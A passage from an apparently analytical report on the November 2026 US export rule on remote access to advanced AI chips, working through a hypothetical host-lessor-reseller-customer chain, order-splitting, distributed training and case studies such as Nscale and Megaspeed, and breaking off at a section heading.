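The wording that National Law Review's article quotes is narrower, since the presumption arises when "a data center" declines to answer, and R isn't a data center. L could argue that the presumption therefore doesn't apply, but this probably wouldn't help much. A reseller that won't say who wants 1,024 advanced chips has already given L reason to suspect a problem, and awareness of a high probability is enough for knowledge. Katten list an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among the facts that can trigger the licence requirement.

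If L instead asked R for D's identity, received well-forged papers for a fictitious Norwegian company and checked them carefully, L would probably lack knowledge and so need no licence. L's responsibility then resembles delegation more than reliance, since L has to make proper inquiries but doesn't guarantee the answer. L would still have to act if it later learned the truth, because continuing to serve D would then be a prohibited use that L knew about.

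### Is H "in possession"?

H keeps the servers in its locked building, decides who may enter and can cut the power. WilmerHale describes the rule as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. BIS lists the "owner, operator of the overseas data center" among the parties that might need a licence after a change of use, and H is both in the ordinary sense of the words.

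On the other side, H has no right to use the servers, move them or choose their users. The licence requirement applies to a transfer, and H transfers nothing when R gives D a login. BIS's list ends with "or other party making the transfer", which suggests that owners and operators need a licence because they make the transfer, not merely because the chips are on their premises.

The second argument fits the rule better. H can tell from its electricity meter that L's cluster is large enough for the threshold to matter, but not which company is using it. A duty to get a licence would make little sense for H, because it can't tell whether it needs one.

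If H learns who D is, it might have to stop supplying power even if it was never "in possession" under the new rule. General Prohibition Ten, a much older part of the regulations, forbids anyone to store or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. H could protect itself cheaply with a clause in the tenancy contract that forbids L to serve covered companies above the threshold without a licence. BIS could settle the larger question by stating in one sentence whether possession includes custody of a tenant's equipment.

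### R, which never holds a chip

R knows the most about D and has the best case for being outside the rule, because export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology, and R handles none of these.

Section 744.24 covers indirect access through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains. This mainly prevents L from claiming that R is its only customer. Compute that passes through R counts towards L's threshold, but that alone doesn't mean R needs a licence too.

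There are two better arguments for binding R. The first relies on the phrase "other party making the transfer". R decides which customer gets the servers, so arguably R, not L, changes their use when it replaces the university with D. The supplier's notice supports this reading, since it places the duty on whoever is "using or transferring" the chips for a restricted purpose.

The other argument is that R legally possesses the chips because it has leased whole servers for three months and nobody else may use them. A person who hires a car possesses it without owning it, and a court might reason similarly about R even though the servers remain in H's building. The argument is much weaker for a reseller that buys GPU-hours on a managed cloud, where the provider decides which chip runs which job.

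So the rule may bind R if it leases dedicated servers but not if it buys the same amount of compute by the hour. That would be odd for a rule about who ultimately benefits, because both kinds of reseller know equally well who their customers are.

L may have to use its contract with R to impose duties that the rule doesn't clearly impose. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not entitle data centres to the information they now need. Katten recommend that owners forbid restricted use and resale, and reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate. With such terms, L could end the lease and sue if R lied about D. The regulations also forbid anyone to cause or assist a violation, so BIS might be able to act against a reseller that deliberately hid a covered customer.

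### D and D's own clients

D receives compute and transfers nothing, so licensing mainly concerns the firms that serve it. The notice's reference to "using" the chips could be read to include D, particularly if D logs in to dedicated servers and controls the operating system. In practice, BIS would have little power over a company that owns no American hardware and operates from a country that won't enforce American export law.

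D's dealings with other companies also matter under the rule. Suppose instead that D is a Canadian company with only Canadian owners. According to the preamble, the compute may still be for a covered company if D trains a model for that company, takes part in training one or provides a model to it. If D licensed its finished model to a retailer in Shanghai, the distributor that sold the chips might need to know about that licence, four contracts away.

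This goes far beyond FATF's banking standard, which doesn't require a correspondent to investigate even its customer's customers. Some of the extra reach is necessary, since a covered company could otherwise have a foreign contractor do its training. The wording on "providing" models is harder to defend. Read literally, it could affect a developer with thousands of clients even if only one were in Shanghai, and it doesn't specify how much of the developer's compute would count as being for that client. R would have to ask D about its customers as well as its owners, and D might regard its customer list as its most valuable secret.

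### Several customers and several sites

Suppose L's cluster serves four unrelated covered companies with 256 chips each. Each has access to about 9.2 million TPP, below the threshold, but together they have 36.9 million.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider it unclear whether L must add them together. At one point the preamble describes the control as covering access for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each company, but elsewhere it refers to "companies". WilmerHale's summary implies a combined count. Katten recommend tracking compute for each customer group, which is sensible for subsidiaries of the same parent but does not settle how to count unrelated companies.

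A separate count would let a data centre serve only Chinese customers, as long as none of them rented more than 333 B200s. That seems contrary to the purpose of the rule, although the 50 per cent test might catch some such data centres if one customer dominated. A combined count is also awkward, because a fifth customer that wanted ten chips could push L over the threshold and expose all five leases to the licence requirement, and the first four would have no way to foresee this. Until BIS decides, L would be prudent to add every covered customer together.

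The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The link between them can be purely digital. If D rented 200 B200s in each of two linked buildings, the total would be 14.4 million TPP, although each building alone would provide 7.2 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves covered companies from the rest.

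The definition is easiest to apply to a single company with several buildings. It is less clear how L should count if another lessor owns the second building and R connects the two with its own software, since both lessors might be unaware of the link.

### Services that were already running

A data centre that was already providing "significant" compute to covered companies before publication needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that it must have obtained the licence by then, so an application isn't enough. A data centre that continues without one will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to its future chip supply than a penalty for the current service.

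The rule doesn't define "significant" here, though WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. They also note that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. L ordinarily needs a licence for a transfer, but if D was already using the servers on 18 November and still is, nothing has been shipped and no use has changed.

Timing could matter as much as definitions. If D's 90-day lease began the day before publication, it would end just before the deadline. If the 90 days between publication and the deadline are a true grace period, D could finish its training job without anybody applying for a licence. But D uses L's entire cluster, and BIS says the 50 per cent test has applied since 2023. L might therefore be within the deadline under one section and already involved in a violation of the other.

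### Data centres in the United States and China

None of this applies if H's building is in the United States, because Section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and chips that stay in Ohio undergo none of these. National Law Review's toaster article reaches the same conclusion and notes that the rule's wording refers to foreign data centres. D could therefore rent all 1,024 chips in Ohio without triggering the new control, though other laws, such as sanctions, might still forbid the deal.

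The 2024 cloud proposal would have made American providers identify foreign customers like D, but it never took effect. The gap is strange, because American officials could inspect a building in Ohio and order its owner to cut off a customer far more easily than they could abroad. It exists because export law applies to goods that leave the country, and these goods haven't left.

BIS uses a simpler arrangement for chips that go to China itself. In January 2026, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. According to Steptoe, these chips are subject to a limit of 21,000 TPP and a cap on memory bandwidth. An H200, at about 15,800 TPP, is within the TPP limit, but a B200 exceeds it.

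One condition of that policy, set out in the Federal Register, requires the "ultimate consignee", the firm that finally receives the chips, to use rigorous customer checks to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. This avoids the argument over possession because the duty falls on a single recipient that BIS can identify when it considers the licence. The condition still depends on how well that recipient checks its customers, and BIS may find it hard to inspect the checks of a company in China.

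### Can an export agency regulate a service?

For years, BIS gave cloud companies the opposite advice. It concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

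WilmerHale argues that in the November rule BIS appears to claim new power over a service, including when one foreign company provides it to another. It isn't clear that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its present authority, extends that far.

BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access through cloud services, adds to the doubt. The House passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when the rule came out. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it first. BIS's support for the bill makes it harder to claim that the agency's power was obvious all along, but it doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power, since an agency may ask for a new law only to remove doubt.

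BIS answers briefly in the preamble, calling the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" because companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to obtain the same chips physically. The rule's design provides a fuller defence. Formally, it regulates the movement of chips according to their intended use, not D's access to them. Export controls have long treated goods that might end up in a weapons programme this way, and the regulations already defined a transfer within a country to include a change of end use.

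That defence works well for the distributor, which ships chips across a border and can reasonably be asked who will use them. It is weaker when L changes customers, since the only new event is a login. Bare metal may help BIS here, because giving D a whole server for three months is closer to lending a machine than to selling a calculation. The defence is weakest for the 90-day deadline for existing services, where there is neither a shipment nor a change of use.

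A lessor that challenged the rule in court would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act or violated the Constitution, because the Act exempts most of BIS's work from the general law under which companies challenge federal rules.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and, as of early December 2026, doesn't appear to have published an FAQ. If a court struck down the parts covering existing services and changes of use, the check at the point of sale could survive. L would then have to account for its customers each time it bought more chips, but not when R replaced one customer with another on existing chips.

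## Split orders, sub-leases and hidden owners

When R replaces the university with D, L may have a duty to notice but no means of doing so, while R has the means but perhaps no duty. A use that the rules forbid, or allow only with a licence, can then go undetected because no firm in the chain has both the duty and the means to notice it.

Deutsche Bank had a duty to watch FBME's payments, and its own systems kept flagging them, but it didn't act. That wasn't a gap in this sense, because the bank had both the duty and the means. A lease that the law allows isn't a gap either, though newspapers tend to call such leases loopholes. A regulator can punish a bank that ignores its alerts and write a new rule against a loophole, but to close a gap it has to give one firm both the duty and the means.

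Gaps in customer checks have four main sources. A customer may split its order among several providers, or an approved customer may sublet to someone else. The customer's real owner may be hidden in another country. And firms in the same chain may face different requirements from different governments.

### One order, fourteen lessors

Suppose a training licence were compulsory above 10^26 operations and D wanted to perform that many in 90 days. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, as before, L's cluster would perform about 7.2 × 10^24 in that time, so D needs:

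10^26 ÷ (7.2 × 10^24) ≈ 14 clusters, or about 14,300 chips.

A customer could split a rental order at the threshold equally among 14 lessors that don't know about one another. Each lessor would see only about 7 per cent of the threshold.

D would have crossed the threshold even if all 14 lessors had been careful and honest. Each could have verified D's papers and worked out the most that its own chips could have done. Even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a cluster of this size performs only about 3.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so every lessor could truthfully certify that D had not crossed the threshold on its machines.

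Kryś, Sharma and Egan call this "compute structuring" in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). The term comes from banking, where structuring means breaking a large cash deposit into parts too small for the bank to report.

Lower thresholds are easier to avoid by splitting orders. The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and D could reach that figure with two clusters. It could even use them one after the other, which would require no special training method. But the EU duties fall on developers, as do the duties that California's SB 53 sets at 10^26 operations. A lessor would need to add up a customer's computation only under a licensing scheme that doesn't yet exist.

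Splitting works less well against the US export rule. L's cluster alone is three times the rule's threshold, so D would have to spread 14,300 chips over more than 40 leases. If BIS learned that the leases were connected, it would combine them again under the linked-data-centre test.

### Training one model at separate sites

How serious this gap is depends on whether 14 separate clusters can train the same model together. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, which requires much faster connections than the internet normally provides. Newer methods need far less communication. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the best known of these, DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then pool their changes, update a shared model and continue from there.

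Large companies already train across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the sites aren't public. A company of that size can probably arrange fast private links, which 14 unrelated lessors would have no reason to provide.

Training over slower links has improved quickly. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reported roughly the same model quality as ordinary training with 400 times less bandwidth. *DiLoCoX* (2025) described training a model with 107 billion parameters over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a speed that some households can buy. By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, but Kryś and colleagues note that these models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size.

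The most direct study of the threat, Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), simulates a well-funded developer that spreads its hardware over many small sites with consumer-grade internet connections. Rahman concludes that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold, but at a cost nobody would currently pay unless regulation blocked the usual way of training.

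That conclusion is an extrapolation. According to Rahman, the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train a model with 72.7 billion parameters. This is about a two-hundredth of D's target and a fifteenth of what D would do on one of its 14 clusters. Most of the simulator's efficiency figures come from experiments on much smaller models. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact numbers above 10^26 operations substantially uncertain.

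Others are more cautious. The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds the results promising mainly for models of a few billion parameters and says that clear measurements of cost across distant sites are lacking. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, considers internet training technically feasible at the scale of leading models but concludes that the groups pursuing it are unlikely to gather that much compute this decade.

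Epoch's doubt applies less to D, which would rent its chips in large blocks and wouldn't have to recruit thousands of small contributors. Coordinating 14 sites should also be easier than coordinating hundreds. Technical difficulty is therefore probably a weak safeguard at 10^26 operations, even though no published run has come close to that figure. Cost is a better safeguard, since the 14 leases would come to about $93 million at the hypothetical price of $3 per chip per hour, before any loss of efficiency. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try.

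Mueller, a stronger sceptic, argues that governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as an objection that supporters of compute rules must answer. Part of the answer is that the new methods for training at separate sites don't reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and usually raise it because they are less efficient. A regulator may still be able to count the chips even if it can no longer recognise a large training run by its building.

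### What a register of large leases would add

A single lessor has little chance of recognising a split order. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data a cluster exchanges with outside addresses, but they expect this to be difficult unless cloud companies share information.

A shared register would let a regulator routinely add up all the leases held by the same corporate group. Each lessor would report its end user, the user's ultimate parent company, the number and model of chips, their location and the dates of the lease.

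| Over 90 days | What one lessor can calculate | What the register adds up to |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,024 | 14,336 |
| Operations at 40 per cent utilisation | 7.2 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Most operations possible in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

The total would give the regulator a reason to ask whether D had trained one large model. It wouldn't prove that D had, because D might be running 14 unrelated products. The regulator would also have the names of 14 firms that could suspend service if D refused to answer.

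The register would have to include quite small leases, or customers could avoid it by splitting their orders further. The proposed international agreement on artificial superintelligence would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, but Rahman's simulations suggest that even this leaves too much room for evasion. Rahman recommends limiting memory as well as speed, and keeping a register of chips that records who possesses each one and when it changes hands or goes out of use.

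A chip register, unlike a lease register, would list L's 1,024 chips under L's name whether R rented them to D or to the university. It would help a regulator find an undeclared cluster, but it wouldn't show that one customer was behind 14 declared ones.

Governments have barely started on either. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. That would show what H and L have but would not identify D. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Southeast Asian providers must now use Nvidia's own tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, to become Nvidia cloud partners. However, a chip supplier's private records cover only its own products.

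A lease register would contain commercial secrets, such as which developer was about to expand, so lessors should be able to add entries without seeing their competitors' entries. The register would also miss a customer that rented through 14 front companies with no visible connection, because the regulator would see 14 medium-sized customers.

### A new user behind an approved one

Suppose L has checked the Canadian university thoroughly. The university finishes its research a month into the lease and sublets the remaining two months to D. L's file on the university remains accurate, H's meter still shows busy servers, and R receives the same payments from the same account. Only the university knows about D, and it thinks of itself as a customer, so it may not know that anyone expects it to check D's owners.

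Such resale is ordinary in this business. After the November rule, Asian neoclouds that had counted on Chinese customers tried to sell their spare capacity to American buyers, according to an executive quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. His company is building an exchange for compute, so he has an interest in an active resale market, but its price index did fall. An hour on Nvidia's B300 cost $7.72 at the end of October and 7 per cent less a few weeks later. A tenant with a fixed lease and too little work has a strong reason to sublet and recover some of the cost.

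The simplest remedy is to treat anyone who sublets as a reseller. The university would then have to identify D, and the lease would require it to give R and L D's name before D received a login. Small arrangements would need an exemption, or every university that lent a few chips to a partner laboratory would have to run a compliance programme.

A criminal case in Singapore concerns the same problem in hardware sales. On 27 February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers from the American suppliers Dell and Supermicro. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that two of the men allegedly made a false promise in 2024 that only the authorised end users would receive the servers. They were the chief executive and chief operating officer of Aperia Cloud Services, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore court sets RM3.28m bail for suspect in Nvidia fraud case* (2025). The third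 man allegedly told Supermicro in 2023 that the end user would be his own company, Luxuriate Your Life.

The charges are allegations, but Singapore's law minister said publicly that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He thought the servers contained Nvidia chips subject to US controls but did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. The investigation began with an anonymous tip, not a report from any firm in the chain.

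Dell and Supermicro evidently had statements about the end users, so requiring them to ask the buyer would have added nothing. If the charges are true, only the accused knew the statements were false. It would have been more useful to require suppliers to confirm the statements with someone who gained nothing from the sale, ideally the host of the data centre named as the destination. The host can say whether equipment with particular serial numbers arrived, which tenant it belongs to and whether it is still there six months later. A supplier that had to obtain this confirmation might have discovered a diversion much sooner.

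### Nscale, Spring and ByteDance

A customer may hide a foreign owner from everyone or only from the public. In the case of Nscale, a British neocloud, the relevant firms seem to have known about the foreign owner.

On 18 September 2026, Nscale filed a prospectus for a New York share listing. It reported revenue of $33.0 million for 2025 and warned that it depended on a few customers, but did not name the largest. Five days later, the Financial Times identified that customer as Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, Dina (2026) separates what the filings establish from what the newspaper reported.

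An exhibit to an earlier draft of the filing contains a $105 million loan agreement, signed on 12 June 2025 and restated on 22 September 2025, with Macquarie Bank acting as agent. The loan financed 2,304 B200 chips at Nscale's data centre in Glomfjord, Norway, and the agreement names a cloud contract between Spring and an Nscale company. Neither document mentions ByteDance, so the connection between Spring and ByteDance rests on the Financial Times' reporting. The newspaper described the arrangement as legal.

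Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* puts Spring's payments at $24 million, or 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue that year. It also reports that, because of Spring's owner, Macquarie's loan conditions required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and to report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might break US export controls. A third party carried out due diligence on Spring and ByteDance.

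On this account, Nscale and Macquarie both knew the real owner, and Nscale had agreed to watch the use. Investors and the public knew neither. No further identity check would have changed the outcome, because the law allowed the lease. Only a licence requirement could have done so, and the November rule now supplies one:

2,304 × 36,000 = 82,944,000 TPP.

That is nearly seven times the threshold of 12 million. If the lease is still running, Nscale needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue it, unless the exemption for recommender systems covers ByteDance's use. BIS could also argue that the chips needed a licence from the start if Spring used more than half of the site's compute.

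The loan also shows that a lender can require monitoring where the law doesn't. Macquarie had no access to the servers, but it could make monitoring a condition of the loan that paid for them. However, Nscale had to report to Macquarie on the customer that provided most of Nscale's income, and that customer's payments were presumably helping to repay the loan, so neither company had much to gain from finding an anomaly. The reports would be more useful if a regulator also received them.

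### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is a harder case because both its ownership and the destination of its chips are in dispute. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a 2025 New York Times investigation. By that account, 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created Megaspeed as an offshore unit in 2023. Megaspeed then spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips, and allegedly either gave Chinese companies access to them or sent them on to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties. Megaspeed says its business was lawful, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

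Two governments have since confirmed that they are investigating, but neither has confirmed the allegations. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports a timeline that the US Commerce and Justice Departments published on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list and US officials inspected the company. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has disclosed no charges.

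Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating whether servers that Megaspeed and other companies exported to Malaysia went on to another country, contrary to the companies' declarations. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that police did not find enough evidence to establish an offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role.

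Her role shows how a list of directors can leave out someone who controls a company. The Straits Times reports that she was a director from March to November 2023, but US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Singapore's government has described her as one of the people who controlled the company. A supplier that looked up the directors in 2024 might not have found her name.

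Nvidia and the server makers could tell how much Megaspeed was buying, and Megaspeed knew who used the servers. American investigators had suspicions at least five months before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. A $2 billion order from a company about a year old was reason enough for suppliers to ask who had founded and financed it. If the account of 7Road's role is right, the most useful duty would have been for suppliers to find this out before they accepted Megaspeed's first large order.

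If 7Road or another Chinese company still owned Megaspeed at the time, the sales may have broken the October 2023 licence requirement. If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent and only rented compute to Chinese customers, the rules then in force arguably allowed it. An ownership check would have shown which was true, but not whether servers later left Malaysia, which only a host or an inspector could confirm.

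### Firms that answer to different governments

Singapore's home affairs ministry says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it prosecutes false statements made in Singapore. If R were a Singapore company, it could tell the truth about D and serve D without breaking Singapore law. L might need an American licence for the same transaction, but would depend on R for the facts about D.

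Investigators have the same difficulty. American officials had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, but Singapore learned of this only on 24 June 2025, four months after opening its own case. Singapore's police wanted records from Supermicro, which gave "limited cooperation", and they have repeatedly asked American authorities for help. The country's law minister had complained in March 2025 that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders". A traceback that is meant to take three days could take years if each answer has to pass between governments.

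Differences in law also affect where companies do business. Boursorama's *Nscale sous surveillance pour ses contrats avec Tencent et ByteDance* notes that Nscale, as a British company, has historically faced looser export rules than American cloud providers. The Financial Times reported on 1 December 2026 that Nscale had signed about $3 billion of deals with Chinese companies. One of these deals would give Tencent about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia from early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*.

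A similar plan in Malaysia involved even more firms. Aolani Cloud, which has a Cayman Islands holding structure, would own and operate 36,000 B200s for ByteDance to use, and Aivres would supply the servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* valued the cluster at about $2.5 billion and reported that Nvidia had no objection. Nvidia said its finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before the partner receives chips. Aolani had been renting H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, so it already knew who the user was. Here too, a duty to identify the user would have made no difference under the rules at the time.

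The November rule narrows these differences because its duties apply wherever the chips are located outside the United States. It had an effect before BIS was known to have decided any licence application. The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had abandoned a $150 million lease of B300 chips in Indonesia. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) adds that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half in advance, where 15 per cent is usual. The provider plainly knew its customer, and the deal ended once the law required a licence for that customer, without anyone having to uncover a hidden owner.

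The rule has also hurt firms that may have done nothing wrong. Nvidia reportedly told server makers to stop all shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* quotes a cloud executive as saying that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence while the 90 days were running out. Banks de-risked in a similar way after stricter enforcement, but a chip supplier can cut off four countries with one instruction. A neocloud in Johor with no Chinese customers would lose its deliveries too.

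## Who should carry which duty

The neocloud in Johor would lose its deliveries because of what other data centres' customers might do. A law that held a different firm responsible could spare the neocloud, but might also let more covered companies through. Lawmakers could put the duty on the firm that contracts with the end user, on the owner or lessor of the chips, on the chip supplier, or equally on every firm in the chain. They could also make each firm responsible for the function it performs.

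### Two tests from liability law

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it for the least money. Applied to compute, this principle would give the duty to whichever supplier could keep prohibited customers off the chips at the lowest total cost, including the cost of mistakes. A supplier could refuse every foreign customer with almost no paperwork, but this would impose costs on the honest customers it turned away.

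Reinier Kraakman's article *Gatekeepers* (1986) asks when the law should penalise one party for failing to stop another's misconduct. A gatekeeper, in his sense, can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant can by refusing to sign false accounts. Kraakman set four conditions for making gatekeepers liable:

- Practicable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter serious misconduct.
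- The gatekeeper's own business interests don't already give it enough reason to refuse.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer could turn to.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The first two conditions hold for most compute chains. The end customer may be in a country that won't enforce an American penalty, and the host, lessor and reseller all earn money from its work. It is harder to find one firm that meets the other two. The reseller can cheaply find out who the end customer is but may be unable to stop it. The lessor can stop the end customer but may not know it is there.

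### The firm that contracts with the end user

The GPU reseller could check the end customer because it already deals with that customer. Its sales staff have met the customer's managers, and its accounts show where the customer's money comes from. The bare-metal lessor would check only the reseller, and the colocation host would check only the lessor.

Heim and colleagues base much of their case for regulating compute providers on the providers' relationships with AI developers. They compare providers with airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding. But they had in mind providers that own their data centres, so they did not have to decide whether a reseller or a lessor should carry the duties. The 2024 cloud proposal applied the idea to resellers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce acknowledged the objective behind the proposal's identification duties without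 endorsing the duties themselves.

Calabresi's test favours the reseller for the identity check. The reseller can ask for the customer's company papers during the sale, which takes a few hours' work. The host would have to send the same request through the lessor and the reseller to a company it has never dealt with.

R does badly on Kraakman's third condition. If R refuses, D can try another reseller, and if D is R's only large client, R may not refuse at all. D could even set up R, and a rule that relied on R alone would then leave D to check itself. A Chinese company allegedly created Megaspeed in much this way, though Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties.

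Supporters can answer that L still has to check R, and that properly checking R's owners would reveal D behind R. A regulator could also tell every lessor to refuse resellers that don't do their checks, as the telephone traceback rules allow for calls. Both are good answers, but they require L to do more than glance at a company register. Once L has to investigate R's owners and cut R off, the contracting firm no longer carries the duty alone.

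### The owner or lessor of the chips

US export officials have twice based duties on a party's connection to the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required any application for a data centre's advance approval to come from the owner of the chips. WilmerHale reads the November 2026 rule as covering anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it.

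The best reason to choose L is that it has a lot to lose. Anyone can register a reseller in a day and abandon it after a fine, but L can't easily walk away from its chips. Its 1,024 chips would be worth roughly $71 million at the price reported for Aolani's planned cluster in Malaysia, which is about $69,000 per B200, including each chip's share of the other equipment. L will also want newer chips in a few years, and a bad record could make suppliers refuse to sell to it.

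L also meets Kraakman's third condition better than R does, because it can take back the servers even if R or D objects. D could still look for another lessor, but finding one becomes much harder if the same law covers every owner of such chips, as the November rule roughly does outside the United States.

The main objection is that L would be answering for a customer it has never met. This objection is fairly weak for a lease of 1,024 chips, because L can withhold the servers until R names D and L has spoken to D. It is much stronger for a marketplace. A small company that rents out eight spare chips for a weekend can't sensibly investigate the renter's owners, whereas the marketplace already holds the renter's account and payment details.

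Ownership can also be a poor guide to control. A bank that finances servers through a lease may legally own them but employ no one who can interpret a network log. The 2025 framework dealt with this by requiring separate authorisations for the owner and the operator if they were different companies. A simpler rule would put the duty on whichever firm can take the servers back from the user, which is L in the example.

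### The chip supplier

A supplier has no access to L's servers after the sale, but it has leverage because L will probably want to buy from it again. The November rule uses this leverage by requiring the supplier to ask for the data centre's customer checks, as National Law Review explains.

Some members of Congress want suppliers to do more. The Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. According to a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, published by Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it overwhelmingly in 2026, and a companion version went into the Senate's annual defence bill. With tracking, the supplier would know if L's servers left H's building, but not if R replaced one customer with another.

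This allocation is attractive because a regulator can supervise a handful of chip and server companies much more closely than hundreds of lessors and an unknown number of resellers. A refusal by Nvidia is hard to get around, which helps with Kraakman's third condition. Suppliers can also compare orders from many data centres, so they might notice that a year-old company is buying $2 billion of chips.

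However, the supplier is the firm furthest from D. It runs its checks when it sells the chips, and D may arrive partway through their working life. The threat to withhold future sales means little to a lessor that already has all the chips it needs. A supplier that can't easily tell lawful customers from unlawful ones may also refuse both.

There is already some evidence of such over-blocking. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia told cloud partners worldwide to provide at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms. Sales and regional teams gave the instruction verbally, and it applied only to new deals. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. One Singapore-based group said it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

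After the government announced the November rule, sellers reportedly went further. Singh writes in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that, according to CNBC, the sellers told neoclouds to exclude Chinese firms altogether if they wanted to keep buying Nvidia's chips.

Neither private rule matches the law. In L's cluster, the 51 per cent rule would let Chinese companies rent 501 of the 1,024 chips, or about 18 million TPP. Covered companies can rent only 12 million TPP without a licence, so L might still need one if it followed only this rule. The sellers' rule would let Chinese companies rent no chips, so L would have to turn away customers it could lawfully serve. The law lets those companies rent up to 333 B200s without a licence and any number for a qualifying recommender system.

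The sellers' caution makes commercial sense. Greenberg Traurig's guide puts the maximum civil penalty for an export violation at about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If another buyer wants the same chips, refusing a neocloud costs the seller almost nothing, while the neocloud loses its supply and has nobody to appeal to. Banks de-risked small respondent banks in the same way, but neoclouds have fewer alternative suppliers. Under Calabresi's test, the neocloud's loss counts as well as the seller's, so giving the duty to the supplier may cost much more than the supplier's own compliance budget suggests.

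But the evidence is limited. Mint's summary of the CNBC report attributes the warning to two unnamed people, and it doesn't say how many sellers gave it or whether any has cancelled an order. Some of the refused business might have needed a licence anyway. The reports also describe sellers looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese customers, which suggests that refusing the business had a cost.

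A government that wants suppliers to keep checking customers could make them less likely to refuse lawful business by protecting any supplier that has made a defined set of checks, even if a customer later turns out to have lied. It could also confirm in writing that serving covered companies below the threshold is lawful. Both measures would help, but neither would persuade a supplier that already has more orders than chips to take on a complicated customer.

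### Every firm equally

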